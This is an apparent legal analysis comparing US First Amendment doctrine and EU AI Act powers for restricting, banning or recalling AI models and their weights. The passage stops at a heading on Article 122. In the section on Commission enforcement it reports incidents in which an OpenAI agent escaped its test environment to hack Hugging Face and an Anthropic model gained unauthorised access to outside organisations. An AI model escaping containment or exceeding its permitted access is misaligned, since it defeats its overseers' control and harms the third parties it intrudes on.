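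The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the AI researcher Peter Henderson opened the argument over outputs in 2023 by writing that the First Amendment covers a chatbot's text, largely because people have a right to read it. The argument over weights followed in early 2024, after the Commerce Department asked for comments on the risks of open-weight models. A group led by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla warned that courts might find export controls on publishing weights unconstitutional, citing the encryption cases.

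### Weights as instructions to a machine

Rozenshtein thought the encryption cases supported the opposite conclusion. Judges had protected source code because programmers read it and learn from it, but nobody reads weights. To illustrate, he compared a few lines of code that build a toy model with that model's weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't understand the weights by looking at them, and a real model has billions of them. People share weights mainly so that computers can run them.

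He anticipated the reply that weights are a kind of scientific data. The raw output of a DNA sequencer is just as hard to read as weights, and the First Amendment may well protect it. He answered that a sequencer's output describes something in the world, whereas weights are mainly used to make a computer do something.

Rozenshtein then joined the legal scholars Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield to defend SB 1047, a failed California bill on the safety of the largest models. Their Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, added that no human writes weights either, because an automated training process sets them. It argued that weights fail both parts of an old Supreme Court test for expressive conduct, which asks whether somebody meant to convey a particular message and whether the audience was likely to understand it.

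That test is weak support, because in *Hurley* (1995), a case about who could march in a Boston parade, the Court said that protection does not depend on a particular message. Otherwise, it said, protection would never reach the paintings of Jackson Pollock. The claim that weights are unreadable is stronger, but it depends on how well researchers can currently interpret them. Salib and his co-authors pointed out that leading experts had needed months to begin unpacking one medium-sized model. Researchers have got better at this since 2024, and many download weights to study them.

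This gives some publishers a better claim than others. Under the test that the Third Circuit adopted for gun files in 2026, a court looks at who is communicating with whom through the code. A laboratory that releases a small model with a paper explaining how it works could name its readers and say what they learn. A company that releases a large model for businesses to run cheap chatbots would find that much harder. The government would repeat Kerr's padlock objection to both, since people can learn about anything by studying it.

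Rozenshtein allowed two exceptions. If someone published weights to protest AI regulation, the lenient *O'Brien* test would apply. And a limit on sharing weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate the rights of players. He thought the second exception rarely mattered, because most users reach models through the cloud and do not need the weights. That reasoning is fair in case A if a comparable hosted model is available. It fails in case B and is weak in case C, where the user may want to run a model privately or change it.

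### Weights as a compilation of speech

The most direct reply came from Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Paradis, a lawyer whose doctoral thesis was partly about how to choose training data, objected to calling weights instructions. In Paradis's view, the instructions are the algorithms that do the arithmetic, and the weights are the data those algorithms work on, which in a language model represent an enormous body of human writing.

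Limits on publishing pure speech, such as words and pictures, usually face strict scrutiny. People also choose what goes into a model's training data and how much weight it gets. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC, and Chinese developers filter their training data because their government cares which ideas a model contains. The law already treats similar choices as expression, such as those made in compiling an anthology. Paradis therefore concluded that a model built from speech by editorial judgment deserves at least as much protection as its parts.

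Paradis did not think it mattered that weights are unreadable in raw form, since a digital photograph and the pits on a CD-ROM are also unreadable until a machine decodes them.

The argument seems weakest in this comparison. Decoding a photograph gives back the picture the photographer chose to publish, whereas running a model produces new text that depends on the user's request and that the developer has usually never seen. Paradis admitted that models abstract from their sources far more than a compressed file does, but did not see why that should matter under existing doctrine. One reason it should matter is that the First Amendment protects an anthology for the sake of people who can read it, and nobody can recover the training documents from a model, apart from passages it has memorised. Developers also now improve models a good deal by training them on problems with checkable answers,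 and the skills that worry security officials may come more from that training than from anyone's selection of texts.

Mark and Scher reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Paradis. They expect courts to protect the training and inference algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss in Python, but not the weights. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to restrictions on the weights and only the *O'Brien* test to restrictions on the algorithms, because an algorithm usually expresses no more than how to do something. They disagree because Mark and Scher ask which part people use to communicate with each other, while Paradis asks which part contains speech. *Bernstein*, *Junger* and *Corley* were all decided on the first question, so a lower court that follows them would more likely side with Mark and Scher.

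Not all supporters of regulation accept that the encryption cases are relevant. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue against protecting AI outputs as speech, but say that models are not code and are not made of code. If so, publishers of weights cannot simply rely on the principle that code is speech, nor can the government simply rely on *Corley*.

### Whose words a chatbot writes

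A chatbot's answers look far more like speech than its weights do. The difficulty is finding the speaker.

The Lawfare article by Salib and his colleagues argues that a model's output is not a message from any particular person, because developers build models to be able to say almost anything. ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing. It can also say that Paul was the best Beatle, an opinion that the user and everyone at OpenAI may reject. The article therefore treats AI as a tool for making speech, and argues that tools get weaker protection than speech does. It still accepts that courts would strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

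How weak the protection is depends on the kind of law. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel in September, Corbin Barthold, who wrote about AI and free speech at TechFreedom and now works for the trade group NetChoice, gave the example of a tax on ink and paper. In 1983 the Supreme Court applied a demanding test to such a tax and struck it down because it singled out the press. So courts are lenient toward a general rule that happens to affect a tool for expression, but much stricter when a law singles out the tool. AI laws fall in between because they single out AI, but their sponsors can often point to something the AI does other than express ideas.

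Atkinson and colleagues go further than the Lawfare article. They argue that a model's output is not speech, because speech requires an intention to communicate and a model has none. Users are therefore not listeners to speech, and have at most a weak right to receive the output. They add that no binding American decision protects something made without significant and intentional human involvement. Their best-known authority is a 1983 decision in which a federal appeals court refused to consider the free speech rights of Blackie, a talking cat. They would make an exception where the developer directs the model to produce a particular output.

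The case of Blackie the cat does not prove much. Dobson Santiago (2026) points out in *The Listener's First Amendment* that the court denied rights to Blackie but did not address the rights of a person who wanted to hear him.

Mark and Scher identify the user as the speaker. Someone who has a model draft a petition is using it to express a message, much as a painter uses a brush. The model may produce something the user did not expect, but they doubt that a judge would reject the user's speech claim because the tool is unpredictable. This argument works well for letters, essays and pictures, but less well when users ask questions because they do not know the answers, as a great many people do with chatbots.

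### Editorial choices and *Moody v. NetChoice*

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the developer is a second human speaker, relying mostly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because they had not properly examined whether the laws were invalid across the whole range of their applications. To guide them, a majority also explained that choosing and arranging other people's posts is itself expression, just as a newspaper's or parade organiser's selections are.

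Barthold argues that AI companies do the same thing. They choose the training data, decide what behaviour to reward, and set rules on what the model will refuse. When Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024, the public blamed Google, which then changed the product. Barthold contends that nobody would have cared if the outputs had not expressed somebody's choices.

The *Moody* majority expressly did not consider feeds in which an algorithm simply shows users more of what they have already looked at. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Barthold calls a requirement of human choice unworkable, because judges would have to measure how much choice is enough, and a newspaper editor who follows a gut feeling or flips a coin might fail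 the test. This is a good argument against a strict requirement, but it does not settle how a court should treat a model trained to take no particular position on most subjects.

The editorial argument would be strong against a law that told developers which account of the 2020 election a model must give. It is rather weak against a limit on models' hacking ability, since the leading companies already try to stop their models from helping hackers and could hardly claim that the law suppresses their views. An open-weight developer that refuses on principle to restrict its models would be a better plaintiff.

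### Readers, private users and test case C

The user's First Amendment claim does not depend on finding a speaker. *Lamont*, the 1965 case about foreign propaganda in the mail, is the best authority for this. Justice William Brennan wrote separately to explain that the case rested on the First Amendment rights of the people waiting for their mail, not on those of the senders, foreign governments with doubtful rights under the American Constitution. Dobson Santiago reasons from this that a reader can have a claim even when the source of the text has none, as with a chatbot.

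People wrote the *Peking Review* and meant something by it, so Atkinson and colleagues could accept *Lamont* without changing their position. But the case does establish that the government cannot defeat a reader's claim merely by showing that the author has no rights.

Barthold uses *Smith v. California* (1959) to connect readers with companies. The Supreme Court would not let Los Angeles hold a bookseller responsible for an obscene book without considering whether he knew what was in it. Otherwise, booksellers would have stocked only books they had inspected, and the public would have had less to read. The same reasoning applies to a provider's customers in case B.

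For users in case C, *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) is the most promising precedent. Officers searching Robert Stanley's home for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three obscene films, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a state has "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house" what he may read or watch. The Court protected his possession of the films even though the state could have prosecuted whoever sold them to him.

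A person who runs a model on a home computer could therefore argue that it does not matter whether the developer had any right to publish the weights. But *Stanley* has several limits, and they all matter here:

- As Barthold concedes, parts of the opinion rest on the privacy of the home more than on a right to receive information, so a business that runs the model in its offices would get little from it.
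- In 1973 the Court refused to extend *Stanley* to a person importing obscene material for private use. A ban on downloading might survive even if a ban on possession did not.
- In 1990 it allowed states to punish people for possessing child sexual abuse material at home, because of the harm to children.
- A footnote in *Stanley* itself says that governments may still make it a crime to possess things such as drugs, guns and stolen goods.

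The footnote brings the argument back to what a model is. A user who keeps one to ask about history, or to write stories that no publisher would print, looks a lot like Stanley with his films. A user who keeps one that can break into a hospital's network has something closer to a gun, and the harm happens outside the house. (The Second Amendment would help the second user only if a court accepted that software is an "arm" which people bear for self-defence, and that seems a long way off.)

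The scope of the ban would matter too. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, because it shut them out of some of the main places where people exchange views. A ban on running any Chinese model would apply to everyone in the country, most of whom have done nothing wrong, though they could still use American models. A ban on one model with a proven dangerous ability would restrict them much less.

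The argument from listeners' rights could protect too much, because almost any regulated product now comes with words. Dobson Santiago worries that companies will use their customers' right to listen to defeat ordinary consumer protection. He proposes that the First Amendment cover output that communicates ideas to people, but not a system's functional design. He admits that the two can be hard to separate. For example, if a company builds a chatbot to keep a lonely teenager talking, the design defect consists of what the chatbot says.

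That distinction is easier to apply to hacking. A student reads a model's explanation of a software flaw, but a model working as an agent can find the flaw and break in without anyone having to read anything. Barthold, who regards the right to use a chatbot as fairly straightforward, told the September panel that agents make things complicated. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who also defends users' rights, listed agents among the open questions.

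### What judges have said about AI

American courts have so far addressed these questions mainly in lawsuits over harm. The first important ruling was in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother sued the company that made it, which argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, as it often bars suits that blame a film or game for a death.

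Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the case on 21 May 2025, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model would be. She allowed claims that the chatbot was a defective product to proceed.

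People on both sides have read too much into this ruling. Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech, holding only that the company had not yet persuaded her that it is. Her reasoning drew on Barrett's opinion in *Moody*, where Barrett had only raised a question. No appeals court reviewed that reasoning. A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, and the parties settled in January 2026.

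A Georgia state court had none of this difficulty in a chatbot case that same month. ChatGPT had falsely described a radio host, Mark Walters, as an embezzler, and he sued OpenAI for defamation. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company, partly because Walters was a public figure and could not show the degree of fault that the First Amendment requires public figures to prove. She treated the rules for publishers as plainly applicable, though nobody had asked her to decide whether they were.

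If the First Amendment covers what chatbots write, it would probably defeat most injury claims against their makers, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. In a later federal suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

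Two disputes from the summer of 2026 are closer to government restrictions. A California law, SB 976, requires a parent's consent before a child can have a personalised social media feed, and Meta, YouTube and TikTok asked a court to block it. Judge Edward Davila in San Jose refused in August. He found that the companies had not shown that their feeds were expressive, because a program that predicts what each user will like is performing calculations, and the companies' decision to rely on it expressed nothing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that Davila regarded the feeds as a mirror of users' interests. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) is scathing about the decision and attributes it to the question that the *Moody* majority left open.

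A government lawyer could say the same of a chatbot, which also composes its answer for one user from what that user typed. The developer would reply that it has trained the model in what to refuse, how to handle disputed subjects and how firmly to correct people, so the answer depends on more than the user's input. This reply seems right for a commercial chatbot, but it would be less convincing for a raw model that the developer has not trained to follow any rules.

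The other dispute concerns a Minnesota law against tools that can undress people in photographs. The state passed it after people had used Grok, xAI's AI model, to do this to photographs of women and children. xAI sued shortly before the law took effect. The federal trial court refused a temporary order because the company had waited nearly three months, and by early September the court had not considered the free speech argument, according to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026).

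That argument is strong, even if the plaintiff is unsympathetic. In 2020 Minnesota's highest court upheld a law against sharing intimate pictures of people without their consent, even under strict scrutiny. That law required intent and a lack of consent, and it exempted journalism and other legitimate uses. The new law does not mention consent. The lawyer Kathryn Tewson, a critic of Musk and of AI tools, observed that Grok would break the law if she gave it a picture of herself in a sundress and asked for a bikini instead.

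### A ban on publishing weights above a hacking threshold

Minnesota's difficulty comes from its drafting, and a more careful legislature could avoid it. Suppose Congress made it a crime to publish the weights of any model that, in a standard government test, can break into a well-defended company network from start to finish without human help. Companies could still offer hosted access to such a model, and researchers could still publish papers about it, along with source code and the weights of weaker models.

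If a court agreed with Rozenshtein that weights are not speech, and no user had joined the case, the government would win easily. The case would be harder if the court found some expression in the weights.

The government would have a strong initial case under intermediate scrutiny. Stopping break-ins is an important interest, and the Supreme Court has accepted much smaller ones, such as preserving access to broadcast television. The law's aim is also unrelated to suppressing ideas, and developers would keep other ways to communicate their research. The law could still fail if officials abused it. The Lawfare article by Salib and others gives the examples of a regulator rejecting safety certificates without reading them or setting a standard that nobody can meet.

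The government would find it harder to show that the law would do any good. Atkinson and colleagues quote the Supreme Court's requirement that the harms be "real, not merely conjectural", and that the rule relieve them directly and materially. To show that the harm is real, the government could present test results or, better, a record of real attacks in which hackers used open-weight models. Judges would give Congress some latitude on its predictions, as they did in the TikTok case.

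As with an injunction, whether the law would relieve the harm would depend largely on whether anyone can already download an equally capable model. If Zhipu's model can hack as well as the House committees' report suggests, a threshold at that level would be hard to defend. Congress would do better to set the threshold above the best model freely available anywhere, and to raise it as that model improves. With such a threshold and decent evidence, the law would probably survive.

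Strict scrutiny would apply if the court followed Paradis, or decided that a law about what a model can write is a law about content. Mark and Scher rely mainly on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 in 2010, to argue that a law could survive it. An American human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which fought the Turkish state, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. It also wanted to help the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka. The United States had designated both as terrorist organisations, and federal law made it a crime to give them training or expert advice.

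The Court agreed that the law restricted speech and applied a stricter test than intermediate scrutiny, but still upheld the law. It reasoned that even peaceful help could free a group's other resources for violence and make the group look more respectable. It did not require proof of a coming attack, and it gave weight to the judgment of Congress and the State Department about how such groups behave.

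Mark and Scher apply the same logic to open release, because a capable model gives dangerous people skills they would otherwise have to pay for or do without. They think the comparison is strongest for biological weapons and weaker for fears about AI escaping human control, which a judge may find too abstract. Hacking is probably closer to the biological weapons case, since judges already know what a cyberattack is.

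*Humanitarian Law Project* would therefore help the government defend its evidence, but it would help much less in defending the breadth of the ban. The law in that case covered only help coordinated with a listed foreign group or given under its direction. Anyone could still praise the Tamil Tigers independently, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Court was not suggesting that a ban on independent speech would be valid. Someone who uploads weights to a public website isn't coordinating with anyone. Nearly all the people who download them will be students, businesses and hobbyists, whereas the human rights group knew exactly whom it would teach.

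So the facts about everyone else would matter more under strict scrutiny. The challenger would ask how many defenders need to run such a model on their own machines, perhaps because they cannot send confidential code to an outside company. If the government could not offer them something nearly as good, the ban would look too broad. The challenger would also propose milder measures, such as a delay of some months during which software makers use the model to find and fix flaws before anyone publishes it. The government would need evidence that a delay would not be enough, for instance because hospitals and water companies take years to update their systems.

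The government would also have to explain why the law left other ways of getting a model legal. Allowing hosted access is easy to justify, because a provider can watch for attacks and close an account. Allowing foreign weights is harder to justify. If Americans could still legally download an equally dangerous model from a Chinese website, the challenger would argue that Congress was not serious about the danger. Congress could ban those downloads too, but the case would then involve limits on what people may keep on their own computers, and they would cite *Lamont* and *Stanley*.

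## European Union law on banning or withdrawing a model, 2021 to 2026

In the European Union, an argument about banning model weights would probably start with whether the Union has the power to ban them, whereas in the United States it soon turns to whether weights are speech. The Union may act only where its treaties allow, and they give it no general authority over dangerous technology. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the Union harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely across the internal market.

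The EU can use its power to open markets between member states to ban a product, within limits. In 2000 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled a directive against tobacco advertising, partly because forbidding advertisements on ashtrays and parasols did not help trade between member states. In 2004 it upheld a ban on selling snus, a tobacco that users hold under the lip, everywhere but Sweden. Some states had already banned snus and others were planning to, so a common rule prevented differing national laws from dividing the market. On that reasoning, the EU may ban a kind of AI product if member states would otherwise ban it individually, as Italy began to do when it blocked ChatGPT for some weeks in 2023.

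Member states keep responsibility for national security under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. But a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned French rules that made telecoms companies keep records of their customers' communications. The Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied because the state was imposing duties on private companies. An order to a company to switch off its chatbot is the same kind of measure. The Court accepted, however, that a genuine and serious threat to national security can justify intrusions on privacy that ordinary crime cannot.

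### Banned systems and the nudification rule

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI practices such as scoring people on their social behaviour or reading employees' emotions at work. The bans have applied since February 2025 and cover free and open-source products. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so it contains nothing like test case C, a ban on residents downloading or running a model.

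Article 5 applies to AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from the models inside them. A model becomes part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Article 5 therefore probably does not cover a file of weights alone, but it does cover a website that runs those weights.

In July 2026 the Union adopted the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans marketing AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. This ban, the newest, has applied since 2 December 2026. The same package of amendments also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

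A provider breaks the rule if it meant the system to produce such images, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them without significant technical modification and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. A business that uses a lawful system to produce them breaks the ban itself.

This rule is better drafted than the Minnesota law that xAI is challenging, which does not mention consent. A developer who publishes weights cannot filter requests on other people's computers, but it can clean the training data and train the model to refuse. The amendment's preamble lists both as suitable measures. If someone later retrains the model heavily to undress people, the original developer has a good defence.

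The legislators also stated in the preamble that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They considered this justified by the rights of the people depicted and by the ban's narrow scope, which excludes cartoons, consenting subjects and images that do not increase nudity. American courts have not settled whether the First Amendment covers such tools. The preamble does not bind judges, but it makes it harder for the Union to argue later that a ban on another generative system does not affect expression.

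### Duties for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

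Open-source developers are partly exempt. If a provider publishes the weights and the architecture under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, it does not have to prepare the documentation for regulators or for other companies. It must still produce the copyright policy and the summary.

The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes such risk once training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The provider of such a model must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Kimi K3 presumably exceeds this threshold, so these duties would apply even though anyone can download it.

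None of these duties requires a provider to obtain a licence. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, but it can release the model without waiting for an answer. The Union relies instead on a power to intervene.

### Article 93 and the procedure for withdrawing a model

Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping supply and recall as getting back or disabling what customers already have. The terms presumably mean the same for models.

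The Commission's "request" is in effect an order. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Under Article 93, the Commission may demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the Union. The article attaches no such condition to a withdrawal, so on a literal reading the Commission could order the harshest measure more easily than a milder one. A court would almost certainly apply the principle of proportionality and stop the Commission from taking a model off the market just because its provider had written a poor summary of the training data.

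In practice the European Commission would take lesser steps before ordering a withdrawal. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that escalate in sequence: requesting documents, evaluating the model and requiring measures. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use formal powers when those fail.

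*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluating a model, lets officials require the same access to the weights and the computers hosting the model as the provider's own employees have. Officials can also make the provider turn off any logging that would show what they tested.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

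The provider also has a right to be heard. Article 94 of the AI Act applies the procedural rights in the Union's general law on product safety checks, which give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against its product. The authority must state its exact grounds. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority may act first but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

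A provider gets somewhat longer to contest a fine, since the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can see every document the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file, and the Commission can withhold documents even from them in exceptional cases.

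Under the procedural rules, the Commission may order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. It may do so to prevent serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and it needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act.

This option may be open to challenge. The Commission wrote these rules under two articles of the AI Act that let it settle the details of evaluations and fining procedures, and the Act's chapter on model providers does not mention interim measures. A provider could argue that the Commission had given itself a new power, when only the Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers can grant one. The Commission would answer that it was only using Article 93 quickly, and that the product safety law already allows for urgent cases.

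No judge has to approve these measures beforehand. A provider that objects has two months to sue in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. Under the American safeguards from *Freedman*, the censor would bear the burden of going to court.

### How the Commission had used its powers by December 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal questions to providers. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until the AI Office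 sent them.

Two incidents that summer made the questions more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the EU had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

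In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies but said the first requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use the models.

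Lawyers told reporters that the AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test that reaches the internet counts as one. The companies could answer that they never meant to test anything there. The Commission would have an easier case if the model was already on the market, since its provider would then have all the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

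In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. By early December the Commission had not publicly gone beyond asking questions.

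The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include a chatbot app made by the model's developer. The Office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter a company's premises in the Union and order the company to withdraw or recall a system, after notifying the national authority concerned.

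The AI Office has stronger enforcement powers against the system than against the model. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the company obeys, which the Act does not allow against model providers as such. But it has to find that the system breaks the Act. For an ordinary chatbot, that would mostly mean finding a banned practice or a transparency failure, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google*, reported that a separate draft would let six kinds of investigative step each restart the five-year period for imposing fines, up to a limit of ten years.

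### Charter rights against a withdrawal

A challenge to a withdrawal could rely on Article 11 (freedom of expression) and Article 16 (freedom to conduct a business) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and perhaps on Article 13 (scientific research and academic freedom). A court would then apply the proportionality test.

Article 16 is the weakest of the three. The Court of Justice has accepted a broad range of public interference with business, and a company whose only argument was lost sales would probably fail. Article 13 could help a university laboratory that wants to publish weights so that others can check its results, though judges have had few chances to define the article's scope.

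Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is the main protection against a ban or withdrawal, and a challenge should fall within its scope more easily than within the First Amendment's. The European Court of Human Rights, whose case law guides the reading of Article 11, protects the means of sending and receiving information as well as the content. A judge could therefore accept that withdrawing a chatbot limits its users' access to information without deciding whether the chatbot is a speaker. The argument would be a little harder to make for model weights, since hardly anyone gets information from them directly.

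European law has no equivalent of the heavy American presumption against prior restraint. In 2022 the Court of Justice upheld a copyright rule that in effect required large platforms to screen users' uploads before they appeared. The court held that the rule limited freedom of expression but was lawful because the directive contained safeguards against blocking lawful posts. A European judge reviewing a similar restriction would therefore look mainly at how good its safeguards were.

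### *RT France* and an EU-wide ban on a broadcaster

The closest precedent for shutting off a source of expression across the whole Union is the ban on Russian state-backed media. On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council prohibited the broadcasting of several outlets until 31 July. Cable companies, internet providers and video platforms had to stop carrying them. RT France, based outside Paris, challenged the ban, and the General Court (2022) rejected its case on every point on 27 July 2022. It was the Grand Chamber's first ruling under the court's fast-track procedure, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-125/22* (2022).

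RT France argued that the Council had no power to ban its broadcasts, because national regulators supervise broadcasters. The court answered that the Council could act under the Union's foreign policy powers, which let it impose sanctions, and that only the Union could stop the broadcasts everywhere at once. RT France also complained that it had not been heard before the ban. The court excused this because of the extreme urgency in the first days of the war.

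The court accepted that the ban seriously interfered with freedom of expression and applied the test in Article 52(1) of the Charter. It found that the ban had a basis in law. It also found that the ban left the essence of the right intact, because it was temporary and reversible and RT France could still do research and interviews and broadcast outside the Union. The ban's aims were to protect public order and security in the Union from a propaganda campaign and to put pressure on Russia to end the war.

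The court then examined whether the ban was necessary. It found that the Russian state controlled the channel and that the channel's programmes had defended the invasion. RT France suggested milder measures, such as a warning banner or a ban on particular content, but the court found that these would have been less effective and that singling out individual programmes on a 24-hour news channel was nearly impossible.

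The media lawyers Ronan Ó Fathaigh and Dirk Voorhoof, in Inforrm's *RT France v. Council* (2022), raised "serious questions" about this reasoning, although the court had tried to apply the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. Several parts of it look weak. The Council, a political body, banned a broadcaster, a decision that in Europe normally belongs to an independent regulator. The court gave the Council a lot of latitude in judging the danger and relied on a fairly small sample of programmes. The argument that the ban was temporary is also weaker now, since the Council has renewed the ban repeatedly. RT France appealed, but the Court of Justice never ruled, so the reasoning has only a lower court's authority.

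The case shows that a European court may tolerate much more than an American one. The Council openly based its ban on what the channel broadcast, a kind of reason the US Supreme Court avoided relying on in the TikTok case. EU sanctions law also has no equivalent of the Berman Amendment, the US exception for informational materials.

The Council could therefore try to ban a foreign developer's model through sanctions, which would require the agreement of all member states. It could not simply reuse its arguments against RT, because the court relied on a war on the EU's border, a state that directed the channel's output, and broadcasts that defended the war. The RT case has much less in common with a Chinese open-weight model that repeats the Communist Party's account of Tiananmen Square but is mostly used for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets. A ban on a model because it helps people break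 into computers might be easier to defend, because its purpose would be unrelated to opinion.

### Export controls

The Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation 2021/821) controls exports of items that have both civilian and military uses. It rests on the Union's trade powers and applies when an item leaves the Union, including when software is sent abroad electronically or put online for people outside. Most items can move between member states without a licence. The regulation has no general counterpart to the American deemed-export rule, so it would be a poor basis for an order to keep a model from foreigners who live in the Union.

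The Commission did not add an entry for model weights when it updated the regulation's control list in 2025. The nearest existing entry covers software specially designed to create, control or deliver tools for breaking into computers. A general model that can also write exploits does not easily fit that description.

The list also exempts software "in the public domain", meaning software that anyone may pass on with no restrictions other than copyright. The exemption resembles the American publication exclusion, and it is similarly unclear whether publishing software for the first time is an export that needs a licence or makes the software exempt.

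A Dutch case about bird flu research nearly settled the question under the previous version of the regulation. The virologist Ron Fouchier had made the H5N1 virus spread through the air between ferrets, and the Dutch government told him that he needed an export licence before sending his paper to the American journal *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in 2012. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, sued, and in 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government. It held that neither the public domain exemption nor the one for basic research applied to the new findings. An appeals court set the ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, without deciding whether the exemptions applied. A European government that wanted to stop a release of weights would cite the 2013 reasoning, though the ruling no longer stands.

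A member state would first need a control that covers the weights. Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets a member state require a licence for items not on the common list, for reasons of public security or human rights. The public domain exemption is part of the common list, so it would not automatically limit such a national control.

### Article 122, the emergency clause

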